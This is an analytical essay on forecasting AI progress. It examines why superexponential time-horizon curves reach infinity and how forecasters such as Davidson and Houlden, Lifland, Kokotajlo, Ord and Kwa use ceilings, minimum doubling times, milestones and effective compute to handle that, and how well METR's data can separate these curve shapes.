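Software grows exponentially if λα equals β, and its growth rate rises if λα is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden write the second condition as r > 1, where r is λα/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. This r measures the returns to research and is unrelated to the shrink factor, so it is safer to use their full symbol, r_cog.

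The model has its own shrink factor, 2^(β − λα), which is the ratio of each software doubling time to the one before. This factor is constant, and when r_cog is above 1 it is below 1, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. Davidson and Houlden's median estimates are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r_cog of 1.2 and a shrink factor of 0.966. They also assume that software has been doubling every three months and that full automation makes progress eight times faster. The first doubling then takes about 11 days, and software becomes infinite after 11 months.

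Davidson and Houlden don't accept that result as a forecast. They say software must have some limit, since no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. So they add a ceiling on software efficiency, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above that of the first AI that can do all the research, and say the figure involves a fair amount of guesswork. Each doubling of software efficiency lowers r_cog by a fixed amount, so r_cog reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

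This changes much more of the curve than the last few days before infinity. If r_cog starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the start and the ceiling, and after that each doubling takes longer than the last. If the ceiling is 60 doublings away, the shortest doubling takes 82% as long as the first, so growth speeds up only slightly before it starts to slow down.

With the ceiling in place, the model mainly estimates how much progress will occur. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software improvements will compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years. They warn that their rule for lowering r_cog could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen much sooner, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In the second case, growth would follow the curve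 toward infinity for much longer.

Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues use a closely related equation and leave the infinity in it, but treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down.

### Whether a curve can be right until it fails

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defends using such curves more fully. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. People in the field expect growth to leave the curve before then. Exponential curves have the same limitation, since they often describe only the early part of a process that later levels off, but people still find them useful.

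Ord argues that a hyperbola might fit only a short period and still cover a huge range of capability, because it rises so steeply. If the hyperbola predicts that range much better than an exponential does and explains why growth is so fast, it is a successful model. Growth could finally stop at a limit on intelligence itself, or much earlier because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

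The AI 2027 curve shows how large this range can be. It steepens much as a simple hyperbola does, though it isn't one. It takes 41 months to go from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of 1,000 working years, an 8-million-fold increase (almost 23 doublings). If growth followed the curve up to that point and then left it, the curve would have been wrong only about its last four months.

That would be an impressive success, but it depends on the curve being better than the alternatives over the whole range. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their hyperbola to two thousand years of data, and population growth still departed from it within about ten years of their paper. Horizon forecasters have only a few years of data, which a straight line on a logarithmic chart fits about as well as a slightly bent one. Ord's argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects a curve just because it reaches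 infinity, but it gives no reason to think this particular curve is right.

Choosing a point to stop using the curve also leaves the blow-up date with very little value as a forecast. If growth is going to leave the curve first, nothing in particular should happen on that date. The date still affects how steep the curve is beforehand, and growth has to leave the curve by then. How much earlier it leaves depends on the horizon at which the curve fails. On the AI 2027 curve, that would be 11.5 months before the blow-up if the curve fails at one working year, four months if it fails at 1,000 working years and six weeks if it fails at a million. A forecaster who doesn't know the horizon at which the curve fails can't use the blow-up date to predict when growth will leave it.

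Kendiukhov suggests that the date when the curve reaches infinity can also serve as the latest date for any turning point in machine intelligence. People disagree about which level should count as one, but infinity is above them all. In his illustrative model, AI improves exponentially for about ten years until it matches its human engineers, then takes over its own design, and its intelligence reaches infinity 2.2 years later. The AI 2027 curve reaches infinity after 45 months, which could similarly serve as the latest date for any milestone.

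This works only if growth stays on the curve until it passes the milestone. The population curve reached 10 billion in 2006 and infinity in 2026, but the real population is still below 10 billion. If growth leaves the curve before the milestone, the milestone can arrive well after the blow-up date or not at all.

Choosing where to stop is also difficult because an infinite horizon may be possible. Ord compares METR's horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. An engineer can measure reliability by that time or by the percentage of jobs that go right. When the percentage reaches 100, the time between failures becomes infinite. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure rather than from the machine itself.

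Davidson and Houlden can justify stopping their curve because infinitely efficient software is physically impossible. Horizon forecasters can't use that argument, because perfect reliability on one kind of task would be remarkable but physically possible. A horizon can also become infinite at a success rate well below 100%, as the earlier error-rate example showed. Ord adds that an AI with an infinite METR horizon might still be bad at things METR doesn't test, such as learning on the job, and that another AI might do the same tasks with far less computing. Horizon forecasters therefore need a different reason to stop, usually that they have already answered their question.

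### Stopping at a milestone

Lifland and Jurkovic wanted to know when a superhuman coder would arrive, so they used the curve only to find when it would reach the horizon such an AI would need.

They then adjusted for things the curve doesn't cover. They added four months, with an 80% interval from half a month to 30 months, because a superhuman coder has to be much faster and cheaper than a person. They subtracted 1.2 months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. They also allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. A separate forecast covers how long it will take after the superhuman coder to automate the rest of AI research and then to reach superintelligence.

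The forecasters disagree widely about the required horizon. For the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months and Lifland's was ten years. In the newer AI Futures Project model, Lifland requires 125 years for an automated coder, even though it is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, which suggests that these numbers are unsettled. Kokotajlo cut his own requirement from three years to one in April 2026.

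The table shows where all the thresholds fall on the AI 2027 curve, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. The newer model measures doublings in effective compute instead of time, so its thresholds are included only for comparison.

| Required horizon | Whose estimate | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, each doubling 10% shorter | Months, constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | Jurkovic, superhuman coder | 10.0 | 29.3 | 44.8 |
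| 1 year | Kokotajlo, from April 2026 | 13.0 | 33.5 | 58.3 |
| 3 years | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 65.5 |
| 10 years | Lifland, superhuman coder | 16.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 |
| 125 years | Lifland, automated coder | 19.9 | 39.5 | 89.7 |

The longest requirement is 1,000 times the shortest. Choosing the longest instead of the shortest delays the date by almost four years if the doubling time is constant, but by only ten months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Kokotajlo's cut in the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by seven months with a constant doubling time and by less than two months with a shrinking one.

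The curve reaches infinity 8.1 months after it reaches a ten-year horizon, so requiring even a billion-year horizon would delay the forecast by less than 8.1 months. Requiring a shorter horizon can bring it forward by much more. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon required of a superhuman coder runs from one month to 1,200 years, or from 120 times shorter than his central estimate of ten years to 120 times longer. The low end brings the date forward by 8.7 months, and the high end delays it by 4.2. With a constant doubling time, either end would move the date by 31 months.

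A superexponential curve can hide a large disagreement about the required horizon. Lifland required a horizon of ten years, 80 times as long as Jurkovic did, yet in April 2025 both of their horizon forecasts had a median in 2027. The allowance for AI speeding up research would also have brought the medians closer together. The upper ends of their 80% intervals differed more, at 2039 for Lifland and 2033 for Jurkovic, probably because many of the slow runs used constant or lengthening doubling times, where the required horizon matters a lot.

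So two forecasters can agree on a date without agreeing on what an AI has to be able to do. Their agreement adds little evidence, because both dates come mostly from the same curve. On AXRP, Lifland named two big limitations of using horizons, the wild disagreement over the required level and the difficulty of setting the curve's shape. The shape largely determines how much the disagreement matters, as the table shows by giving the date for each threshold under both schedules.

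Near the date when the curve reaches infinity, adjustments for speed and cost can affect the forecast more than the choice of horizon threshold. The interval for making the AI fast and cheap enough is 29.5 months wide, almost three times the time the horizon takes to grow from 1.5 months to 125 years on the shrinking schedule. Someone trying to improve the forecast would therefore learn more from studying speed and cost than from arguing about whether the coder needs a horizon of ten years or 100.

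### Stopping earlier and switching methods

A forecaster can also stop using the curve before it gets so steep. In their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic stopped at one-month tasks and estimated the remaining difficulties directly. The AI 2027 curve reaches a one-month horizon after 28 months and becomes infinite less than 17 months later. But Lifland's median estimates for the remaining difficulties, including speed and cost, add up to 24.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace. By his estimates, the AI would still not be a superhuman coder when the curve became infinite.

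The two methods differ in other ways too, and medians don't add up exactly, but the results point in the same direction. In April 2025, the horizon method gave Lifland a median of August 2027, and the second method gave December 2028. He said he put significantly more weight on the second because he preferred estimating the difficulties one by one to allowing for them by raising the required horizon.

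Stopping earlier makes the dates depend more on the horizon at which the forecaster stops, because the curve is less steep there, and on estimates of difficulties that nobody has measured well. But those estimates are explicit, so others can dispute them. A forecaster who instead follows the curve from one month to ten years assumes that overcoming all these difficulties takes 8.7 months plus the adjustment for speed and cost.

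The method used after the milestone may also reach infinity at a finite date. Davidson and Houlden start their model with an AI that they think is probably closest to the superhuman coder, which is about where the horizon curve stops. If r_cog is above 1, their equation without the ceiling has its own blow-up date. The forecast that AI 2027 uses after the superhuman coder relies more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to reach superhuman AI without AI help, and then accounts for AI speeding up that work. A finite amount of work done at a finite speed takes a finite time, so this forecast doesn't need a ceiling.

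These two ways of continuing give different but overlapping answers. By Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, their model gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

The second part of the forecast still depends on the first after the switch in methods. Lifland said on AXRP that he sees the time until coding automation and the time from there to superintelligence as closely correlated, because both depend on how much capability a given amount of computing and research produces. If full coding automation arrives within a year, that suggests it needed relatively little of either, and the next steps will probably need less too. A simulation that drew the two periods independently would underestimate the chance that both are short and the chance that both are long.

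### Keeping the curve finite

Instead of stopping at a milestone, a forecaster can change the curve so that it never reaches infinity, for example by setting a minimum doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic's stated rule has no minimum, so by the fiftieth doubling the horizon is doubling every 19 hours, less time than it takes to train and test a large new model.

The table shows what a minimum would do to the AI 2027 curve. All figures are in months from the start.

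| Horizon | No minimum | Minimum of 1 month | Minimum of 2 months | Minimum of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| 10 years | 36.9 | 37.0 | 42.2 | 52.3 |
| 125 years | 39.5 | 40.7 | 49.5 | 63.3 |
| 1,000 years | 41.0 | 43.7 | 55.5 | 72.3 |
| Infinite | 45.0 | never | never | never |

If each doubling must take at least a month, the first 15 doublings take the same time as before and bring the horizon to about four working years. Every later doubling takes a month. The curve no longer becomes infinite, and the delay is only three or four days for the ten-year horizon and five weeks for the 125-year horizon. Anyone who objects to the forecast because its curve becomes infinite should accept this version, although it gives almost the same dates for the milestones. If they still dispute those dates, they have to dispute how quickly doublings get shorter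 at the horizons that matter.

A longer minimum of three months takes effect after only four doublings, when the horizon is four hours, and delays the 125-year horizon by two years. So a minimum has little effect on the forecast if it takes effect near or above the required horizon, but below that it becomes one of the forecast's main assumptions.

Returning to exponential growth at a chosen horizon is equivalent to setting a minimum doubling time. For example, if the doubling time stops shrinking when the horizon reaches one working year, it stays at 1.15 months from then on.

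Ord thinks a return to exponential growth is plausible for AI capability in general. As AI takes over research, each round of improvement gets faster, and growth is superexponential. In his example, each round might take 10% less time than the last for a while. But some parts of the work can't get much faster, so the rounds stop shortening. If each round still improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, and eventually levels off as AI nears a ceiling.

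How short the rounds can get depends on the kind of improvement. Ord's examples range from decades for the next generation of chip-making machines to months for better training methods and seconds for changes to the software around a model. He doubts that the fastest kinds can produce much progress on their own. An AI that kept rewriting the software around it would probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same.

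Ord's limit applies to the time each round takes, which he calls the generation time, rather than to the doubling time. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months. The first release doubles the horizon, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and so on. After two years, eight releases have produced 36 doublings, enough to go from 15 minutes to more than 8 million working years. The doubling time keeps falling toward zero, but the horizon stays finite because only a finite number of releases come before any date. Li and colleagues found the same in their equations, where any fixed delay between improving the AI and putting it to work prevents a blow-up, although growth still keeps accelerating.

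This rules out infinity only if each release improves the horizon by a finite amount, which may not be true for a crossover horizon. In the earlier example with two crossing lines, a single release that raised the AI's gain from 9 points an hour to 11 would take its horizon from 40 hours to infinity. A minimum time between releases would not prevent that, because the AI's ability would have improved by only an ordinary amount, even though its measured horizon became infinite.

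The remaining option is a ceiling on the horizon. Davidson and Houlden use a ceiling for software, but a ceiling on horizons is only a possibility. A simple version divides the curve's horizon H by 1 + H/K, where K is the ceiling. When H is far below K, the division changes almost nothing. As H goes to infinity, the result approaches K, so the blow-up date becomes the date on which the horizon reaches its ceiling. The original formula still fails after that date, so the forecaster has to hold the horizon at K from then on. Ord describes a more gradual version, in which a braking term starts tiny and grows until it cancels further progress.

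Even a low ceiling barely changes the date of a milestone beneath it. With the simple version and a ceiling of 1,000 years, the AI 2027 curve reaches a 125-year horizon after 39.6 months, compared with 39.5 months without a ceiling. It takes 40.8 months with a ceiling of 150 years and never reaches that horizon with a ceiling of 100 years.

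## Replacing calendar time with effective compute

A forecast that counts doublings in months relies on each month bringing roughly as much progress as the last. But developers get progress by paying for chips, electricity, data and researchers. If those inputs grow more slowly, the doublings will come more slowly too.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, measures doublings of the time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing used to train the leading AI, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. If a company trains its next model with ten times as much computing, using methods that need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute grows 30-fold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

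### Why progress won't keep a steady pace

On AXRP, Lifland said that investment and chip production can't keep growing at their recent pace for more than a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then. He also guessed that Anthropic had been at least tripling its research staff, a pace no company could keep up into the 2030s. Automation counteracts these slowdowns, because AIs that do research add to the available labor.

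Kwa's February 2026 note for METR gives a rough version of the compute growth the AI Futures Model assumes. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and annual growth then falls gradually from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Growth therefore slows from 0.41 orders of magnitude a year until 2029 to 0.10 in 2058. If compute were the only source of progress, a doubling of the task horizon that takes one year now would take more than four years by 2058.

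AI 2027's forecast also allowed for changing inputs, but crudely. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the delay to smaller research speedups from early AIs, one to slower growth in computing and staff, one to treating the computing used for experiments as a separate input, and the last to new parameter values, mostly for the horizon trend. So about four of the five years come from changes in how fast effective compute grows.

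### The horizon equation in orders of magnitude

In the model, the shrink factor in these units is called the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d. If d is 0.9, each doubling needs 90% as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before.

Let D0 be the orders of magnitude needed for the next doubling, and x the orders of magnitude gained since the start. The doublings form the same geometric series as before, so the horizon is:

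H(x) = H0 · (1 − (1 − d) · x/D0)^(ln 2 / ln d)

The horizon becomes infinite when x reaches D0/(1 − d). If d is 1, every doubling needs the same increase in x, and the horizon is H0 · 2^(x/D0), which stays finite at any finite level of effective compute.

Nobody observes D0 directly, so the modelers calculate it by multiplying the doubling time from METR's chart by their estimate of how fast effective compute has been growing. If the horizon doubles every six months while effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, D0 is 0.5 orders of magnitude. An error in the growth rate doesn't change the forecast date if it applies equally to the past and the future, because doubling the rate also doubles D0. With steady growth, the horizon still reaches infinity after T0/(1 − d), as in the calendar version, so switching to effective compute changes the forecast only when growth speeds up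 or slows down.

The next table shows how much effective compute it takes to reach each horizon, starting from an 80% horizon of one hour with D0 = 0.5. These are round numbers for illustration, not the model's own settings.

| 80% horizon | Doublings from 1 hour | Orders of magnitude, d = 0.9 | Orders of magnitude, d = 0.99 | Orders of magnitude, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
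| 1 working year | 11.0 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 working years | 14.3 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 125 working years | 17.9 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Infinite | no limit | 5.0 | 50 | never |

With d = 0.9, it takes about seven doublings before the next one is half as hard as the first. With d = 0.99, it takes 69, and the horizon by then is about 300 quadrillion working years. So although d = 0.99 eventually gives an infinite horizon, it is almost the same as d = 1 for any horizon that matters to a forecast.

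The horizon probably never reaches that infinity. Kwa's series adds only about seven orders of magnitude of compute by 2058. Even with Davidson and Houlden's highest ceiling, software adds at most another 16 once AI can do all AI research, so the total stays far below 50.

### When compute growth slows

To turn orders of magnitude into dates, a forecaster needs a schedule for effective compute. The table below keeps d at 0.9 and compares three schedules, each starting at one order of magnitude a year. Growth stays at that rate in the first schedule, halves after three years in the second, and falls by 25% each year in the third.

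| 80% horizon | Steady growth | Halved after three years | 25% less each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 working year | 3.4 years | 3.9 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 working years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| 125 working years | 4.2 years | 5.5 years | never |
| Infinite | 5 years | 7 years | never |

The third schedule adds only four orders of magnitude of effective compute in total, however long it runs. An infinite horizon needs five, so the horizon levels off at about 20 working years. That would be enough for someone who thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of ten years, but not for Lifland, who requires 125.

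Slower growth causes a longer delay when doublings don't get easier. Halving the growth rate after three years postpones the 125-year horizon by a little over a year if d is 0.9, but by six years if d is 1.

The two effects can also cancel. If d is 0.9 and the growth of effective compute falls by 10% with every doubling, the horizon doubles at a constant pace in calendar time. METR's chart would then show a straight line even though each doubling needed less effective compute than the last. A burst of spending could also bend the line while d stayed at 1.

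In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much a real slowdown might matter. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of computing for experiments. Since both the horizon and computing grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, these assumptions imply that the horizon is a power law in effective compute, which means d = 1. If computing then grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

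The projection of future computing uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On that path, growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at the 50% level arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at the 80% level arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon is further behind, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

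The projected dates now look too late. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at about 16 hours in the spring of 2026, which is 3.4 doublings short of a working month. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month around the spring of 2028, before the projected slowdown had much effect. The proportional rule could still be right, but the delay would then affect longer horizons instead.

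Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Within each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had balanced model size and data. That slope implies that each doubling of the horizon takes about 0.66 orders of magnitude of effective compute, not far from the 0.5 in the tables here.

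But the line leveled off somewhat at the top, which would mean that doublings get harder (d above 1). When the researchers allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon at the 50% level grew from two years to seven. They call the experimental evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

Their model also assumes that only the compute available for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect. Including human researchers would make little difference by their estimate, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Including AI researchers could make a much larger difference, because they might speed up the growth of effective compute.

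### When AI research speeds up effective compute

The task horizon can grow at an accelerating rate because each doubling needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, or because effective compute arrives faster. In the AI Futures Model, the factor d controls how the increase needed changes from one doubling to the next, and the returns to AI research separately control whether effective compute arrives faster.

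AI 2027's forecast wrongly assumed that if AI made software research twice as fast, software efficiency would improve twice as fast from then on. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so later improvements take more work. On AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme case of an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold. If algorithms were already close to their limit, that AI would make very little progress because there would be almost nothing left to find.

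The new model describes this with two numbers:

- M is how many orders of magnitude of research effort a company gains from one order of magnitude of software efficiency. Research effort is the rate at which useful research gets done. It rises with the number of experiments and with research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting them.
- β is how many orders of magnitude the company's accumulated research must grow by to produce one more order of magnitude of software efficiency. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

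Research effort is proportional to S^M, where S is software efficiency, and the research accumulated so far is proportional to S^β. The growth rate of accumulated research is effort divided by accumulated research, so it is proportional to S^(M − β), and so is the growth rate of software efficiency. If M is greater than β, this rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If M is smaller, progress slows. The equation has the same form as Davidson and Houlden's, with M in place of their λα.

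Suppose M is 0.4 and β is 0.3. A tenfold gain in software efficiency makes research 2.5 times faster, but the next tenfold gain needs twice as much research, so it takes about 80% as long as the last. The AI Futures Project's median values are M = 0.248 and β = 0.315. With these values, research gets 1.8 times faster but the next gain needs 2.1 times as much research, so each tenfold gain takes 17% longer than the last. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. M is greater than β in 38% of the project's simulations.

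This condition applies to a company whose AIs already do all the research, and it counts only improvements in taste. Better coding helps less and less, because even AIs that can write any program instantly have to wait for experiments to run. Lifland recalled that in the model, unlimited coding labor speeds up research only about 15-fold. Taste also has a limit. The model slows progress as AIs approach the limits of intelligence, so effective compute stays finite even when M is greater than β. New chips can keep progress going when M is less than β.

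The table combines the two sources of acceleration. It assumes a fixed supply of chips, software that initially improves by one order of magnitude a year, and D0 = 0.5. It leaves out the limits of intelligence.

| Returns to AI research | Infinite horizon, d = 1 | Infinite horizon, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 0.248, β = 0.315 | never | 7.5 years |
| M equal to β | never | 5 years |
| M = 0.4, β = 0.3 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

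If d is 1, the horizon becomes infinite only if effective compute does, and any limit on software prevents that. If d is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite at five orders of magnitude of effective compute, so a limit matters only if it lies near or below that level. The horizon can therefore become infinite without an intelligence explosion, and an intelligence explosion can happen even if d isn't below 1.

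In the full model, the horizon matters only until the automated coder arrives, and AIs take over the rest of AI research later, so the two hardly overlap. Before the automated coder arrives, AI speeds up research mainly by automating part of the coding.

### How far d moves the automated coder

The date of the automated coder depends heavily on d. In his note for METR, Kwa got a range of 2028 to 2049 by changing only d, and he later tied the 2049 end to d = 1. But Kokotajlo, using his own settings, got 2034 for constant doublings (d = 1) in the AI Futures Project's December post and 2035 in an online comment. A forum reader who set d to 1 on the model's website got 2042.

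These dates differ because of the other settings, the most important of which is probably the horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland requires 125 years, while Kokotajlo required three at the time. With D0 = 0.5, going from three years to 125 takes 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute if d is 1, compared with 0.6 if d is 0.9. By the late 2030s, effective compute may be growing much more slowly than it is now. At a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, 2.7 orders of magnitude would take about 11 years.

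The 2049 date depends not only on d but also on a very long required horizon and on slow growth in the years when the last doublings would happen. Someone who uses Kokotajlo's shorter required horizon can be just as unsure about d and still get a much narrower range of dates. As Kokotajlo pointed out, the model also accepts values of d above 1, which can make the date as late as the user likes.

Kwa objects that the horizon is too vague for anyone to determine d, so two forecasters could reasonably extend the trend with different values of d and neither could show that the other was wrong.

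One of the model's builders has replied that the model uses the horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The modelers extend the trend until it reaches the required horizon, read off the effective compute at that point, and set the share of coding that AI can do to reach 100% at that level of compute. The later steps use effective compute, and any other estimate of the requirement could replace the one from the horizon. The builder suggested an estimate based on the computing power of the human brain, and said the team wanted to add other methods but ran out of time.

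This reply shows that a 125-year horizon doesn't need a precise meaning for the model to work, as long as the effective compute it corresponds to is about right. But that amount of compute is no easier to estimate. In the earlier example, an automated coder with a 125-year horizon needs 4.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute if d is 0.9 and 9.0 if d is 1, so vagueness about the horizon leads to a gap of almost five orders of magnitude in the only number the model takes from it.

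### Forecasting without horizons

Kwa's own model, in the same METR note, leaves horizons out. It follows software efficiency S and the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = 1/(1 + (E50/(C · S))^v)

L is human staff and C is computing, and both follow fixed schedules. E50 is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and computing, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when f is 50%, each of those tasks gets twice as much human labor, and when f is 99%, each gets 100 times as much.

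The number v controls how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation. It has much the same role as d, but it doesn't produce an infinity because f approaches 100% without reaching it.

Software could still become infinite if the feedback were strong enough. When f is close to 100%, human labor per remaining task rises as (C · S)^v, so research speeds up as S^(αv), and αv takes the place of M. But in Kwa's ranges αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the feedback can't make software infinite in any of his simulations. He deliberately ruled this out as one of three conservative assumptions. The other two are that AI never automates all research and that automated tasks can't substitute for the rest.

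Fast growth in computing and partial automation are enough for the model to give a median date of 2032 for 99% automation, even without superexponential horizons or superhuman research taste. An early date for automated research therefore doesn't depend on d being below 1.

The simpler model also has a large uncertainty. Under Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes from 3.0 to 8.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. That spread is slightly wider than the gap between d = 0.9 and d = 1 in the example above, though the comparison is rough because the two models start from different points. Even without horizons, it is still difficult to relate effective compute to real work.

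Kwa expects better data on uplift, meaning how much more work people get done with AI than without it, to narrow the range for v. In an exchange with the AI Futures team, he showed how this might rule out the latest dates. The team's website put coding uplift at the start of 2026 at 1.6, equivalent to AI companies having 1.6 times as many engineers. In Kwa's model, that means AI could do 37.5% of the work. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier and kept following the same curve, it would reach 95% by the time the horizon was 14 years. That horizon is far below Lifland's 125 years, and Kwa thought the automated coder should therefore arrive before about 2045 even with d = 1.

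A team member said that the 1.6 was out of date and should have been 1.8. This raises the 2026 share to 44% and makes the curve steeper. By the same arithmetic, the horizon needed for 95% automation falls from 14 years to about one year. The correction supports Kwa's case against very late dates, but it also shows how sensitive the calculation is to a guessed number, since changing it by 0.2 shortened the required horizon by a factor of about 13.

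The team was skeptical that uplift would give much tighter forecasts, and thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. On AXRP in August 2026, Filan, who worked at METR at the time of recording, said that METR was still trying to measure uplift but no longer really could, because no one wants to give up using AI.

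## Estimating the shrink factor and testing it against measurements

The date of the automated coder depends heavily on d, but forecasters have so far chosen d mostly by judgment, and METR's measurements don't yet narrow it down much.

### Turning judgments into a number

Lifland said on AXRP that the fixed shrink factor of 0.9 in the April 2025 forecast had simply seemed roughly reasonable. He had given superexponential and exponential growth 45% each because he thought superexponential growth was probably right in theory, but saw little empirical support for it and knew that others disagreed. His newer weight on superexponential growth, about 90%, is spread over a wide range of values for d.

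To set that range, he judged how hard various jumps in task length are relative to each other, without looking at what his answers would imply for d. He then chose the value that came closest to those answers. For example, he thinks going from 100-year to 500-year tasks is easier than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, because planning skills carry over from one long project to the next.

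A comparison like this determines d. One hundred working years is 23.5 doublings above one minute. If each doubling needs d times as much effective compute as the one before, the longer jump needs d^23.5 times as much as the shorter one. The table converts some illustrative answers, which are not Lifland's own, into values of d.

| Difficulty of 100 to 500 years, compared with 1 to 5 minutes | d | Effective compute to reach infinity, in multiples of the next doubling |
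|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | no limit |
| Half | 0.97 | 34 |
| A quarter | 0.94 | 17 |
| A tenth | 0.91 | 11 |
| A twentieth | 0.88 | 8 |

If two people agree that the longer jump is easier, but one thinks it is half as hard and the other a tenth as hard, their estimates of the distance to infinity differ by a factor of three. I doubt anyone's intuitions about 500-year tasks are that precise. Lifland's own answers didn't fit a single constant factor exactly, so he used the closest match.

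This intuition has little support within the measured range. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was an easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, while a shrinking factor implies the opposite. That may be a quirk of METR's tasks, and the pattern could still reverse at lengths of months or years.

Lifland also gives some weight to fitting past data, which he thinks is better than not fitting it. But he believes growth will eventually be superexponential whatever the chart looks like today, so he finds it odd to set the factor from the chart, and "a bit cheating" to count a recent speedup in his favor.

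His doubt makes sense if the question is whether horizons will ever become infinite. But the model applies the same factor, d, to every doubling, including those METR has already measured. If past doublings are poor evidence about d because the speedup comes later, the model should let d change with the horizon.

Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well but predict that the horizon reaches infinity in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said forecasters can't avoid this until they find a trend that more of them would extend the same way.

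### What past doubling times can show

METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of about 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. All three periods end on the same date, and each contains the next, so a single speedup around 2024 would produce falling estimates just as a steadily shrinking doubling time would, because periods that start later include less of the slow growth.

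The table compares two invented histories up to the end of 2025. In one, the horizon doubles every 200 days until the start of 2024 and every 100 days after that. In the other, every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| | One change in 2024 | Steady shrinking, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average doubling time since 2019 | 156 days | 166 days |
| Average since 2023 | 120 days | 115 days |
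| Average since 2024 | 100 days | 100 days |
| Next doubling | 100 days | 63 days |
| Infinite horizon | never | September 2027 |

The averages differ by at most 10 days, which is too little to detect in METR's data. Yet one history leads to an infinite horizon within two years, while the other never reaches one.

Despite his superexponential forecast, Kokotajlo leans towards seeing the speed-up as a one-time change, because progress on other benchmarks sped up too and the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning may not last. If he is right, the doubling time should now stay the same or lengthen as that scaling slows.

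A more formal comparison also does not settle the shape of the curve. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating growth, and all four fitted equally well. Linear here means a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, which is ordinary exponential growth. The 95% interval for reaching a 125-year horizon ran from June 2031 to October 2033 on the linear fit, and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic one. The quadratic curve, like the one titotal fitted, does not reach infinity at any finite date.

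Some of the apparent bend may also come from how METR calculated the horizons. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, by up to 20% for recent models. This made growth look faster than it was, and the January doubling times still include the error. Errors in human task times have a similar effect. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that they inflated the 50% horizons of the best models but made no substantial difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

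The early end of the recent trend is uncertain too. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data with a more flexible curve, horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, mainly those of AIs from the GPT-4 era. Some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. These AIs are close to the start of the 2023 and 2024 trends, so the doubling times depend heavily on horizons that a reasonable change of method can shift.

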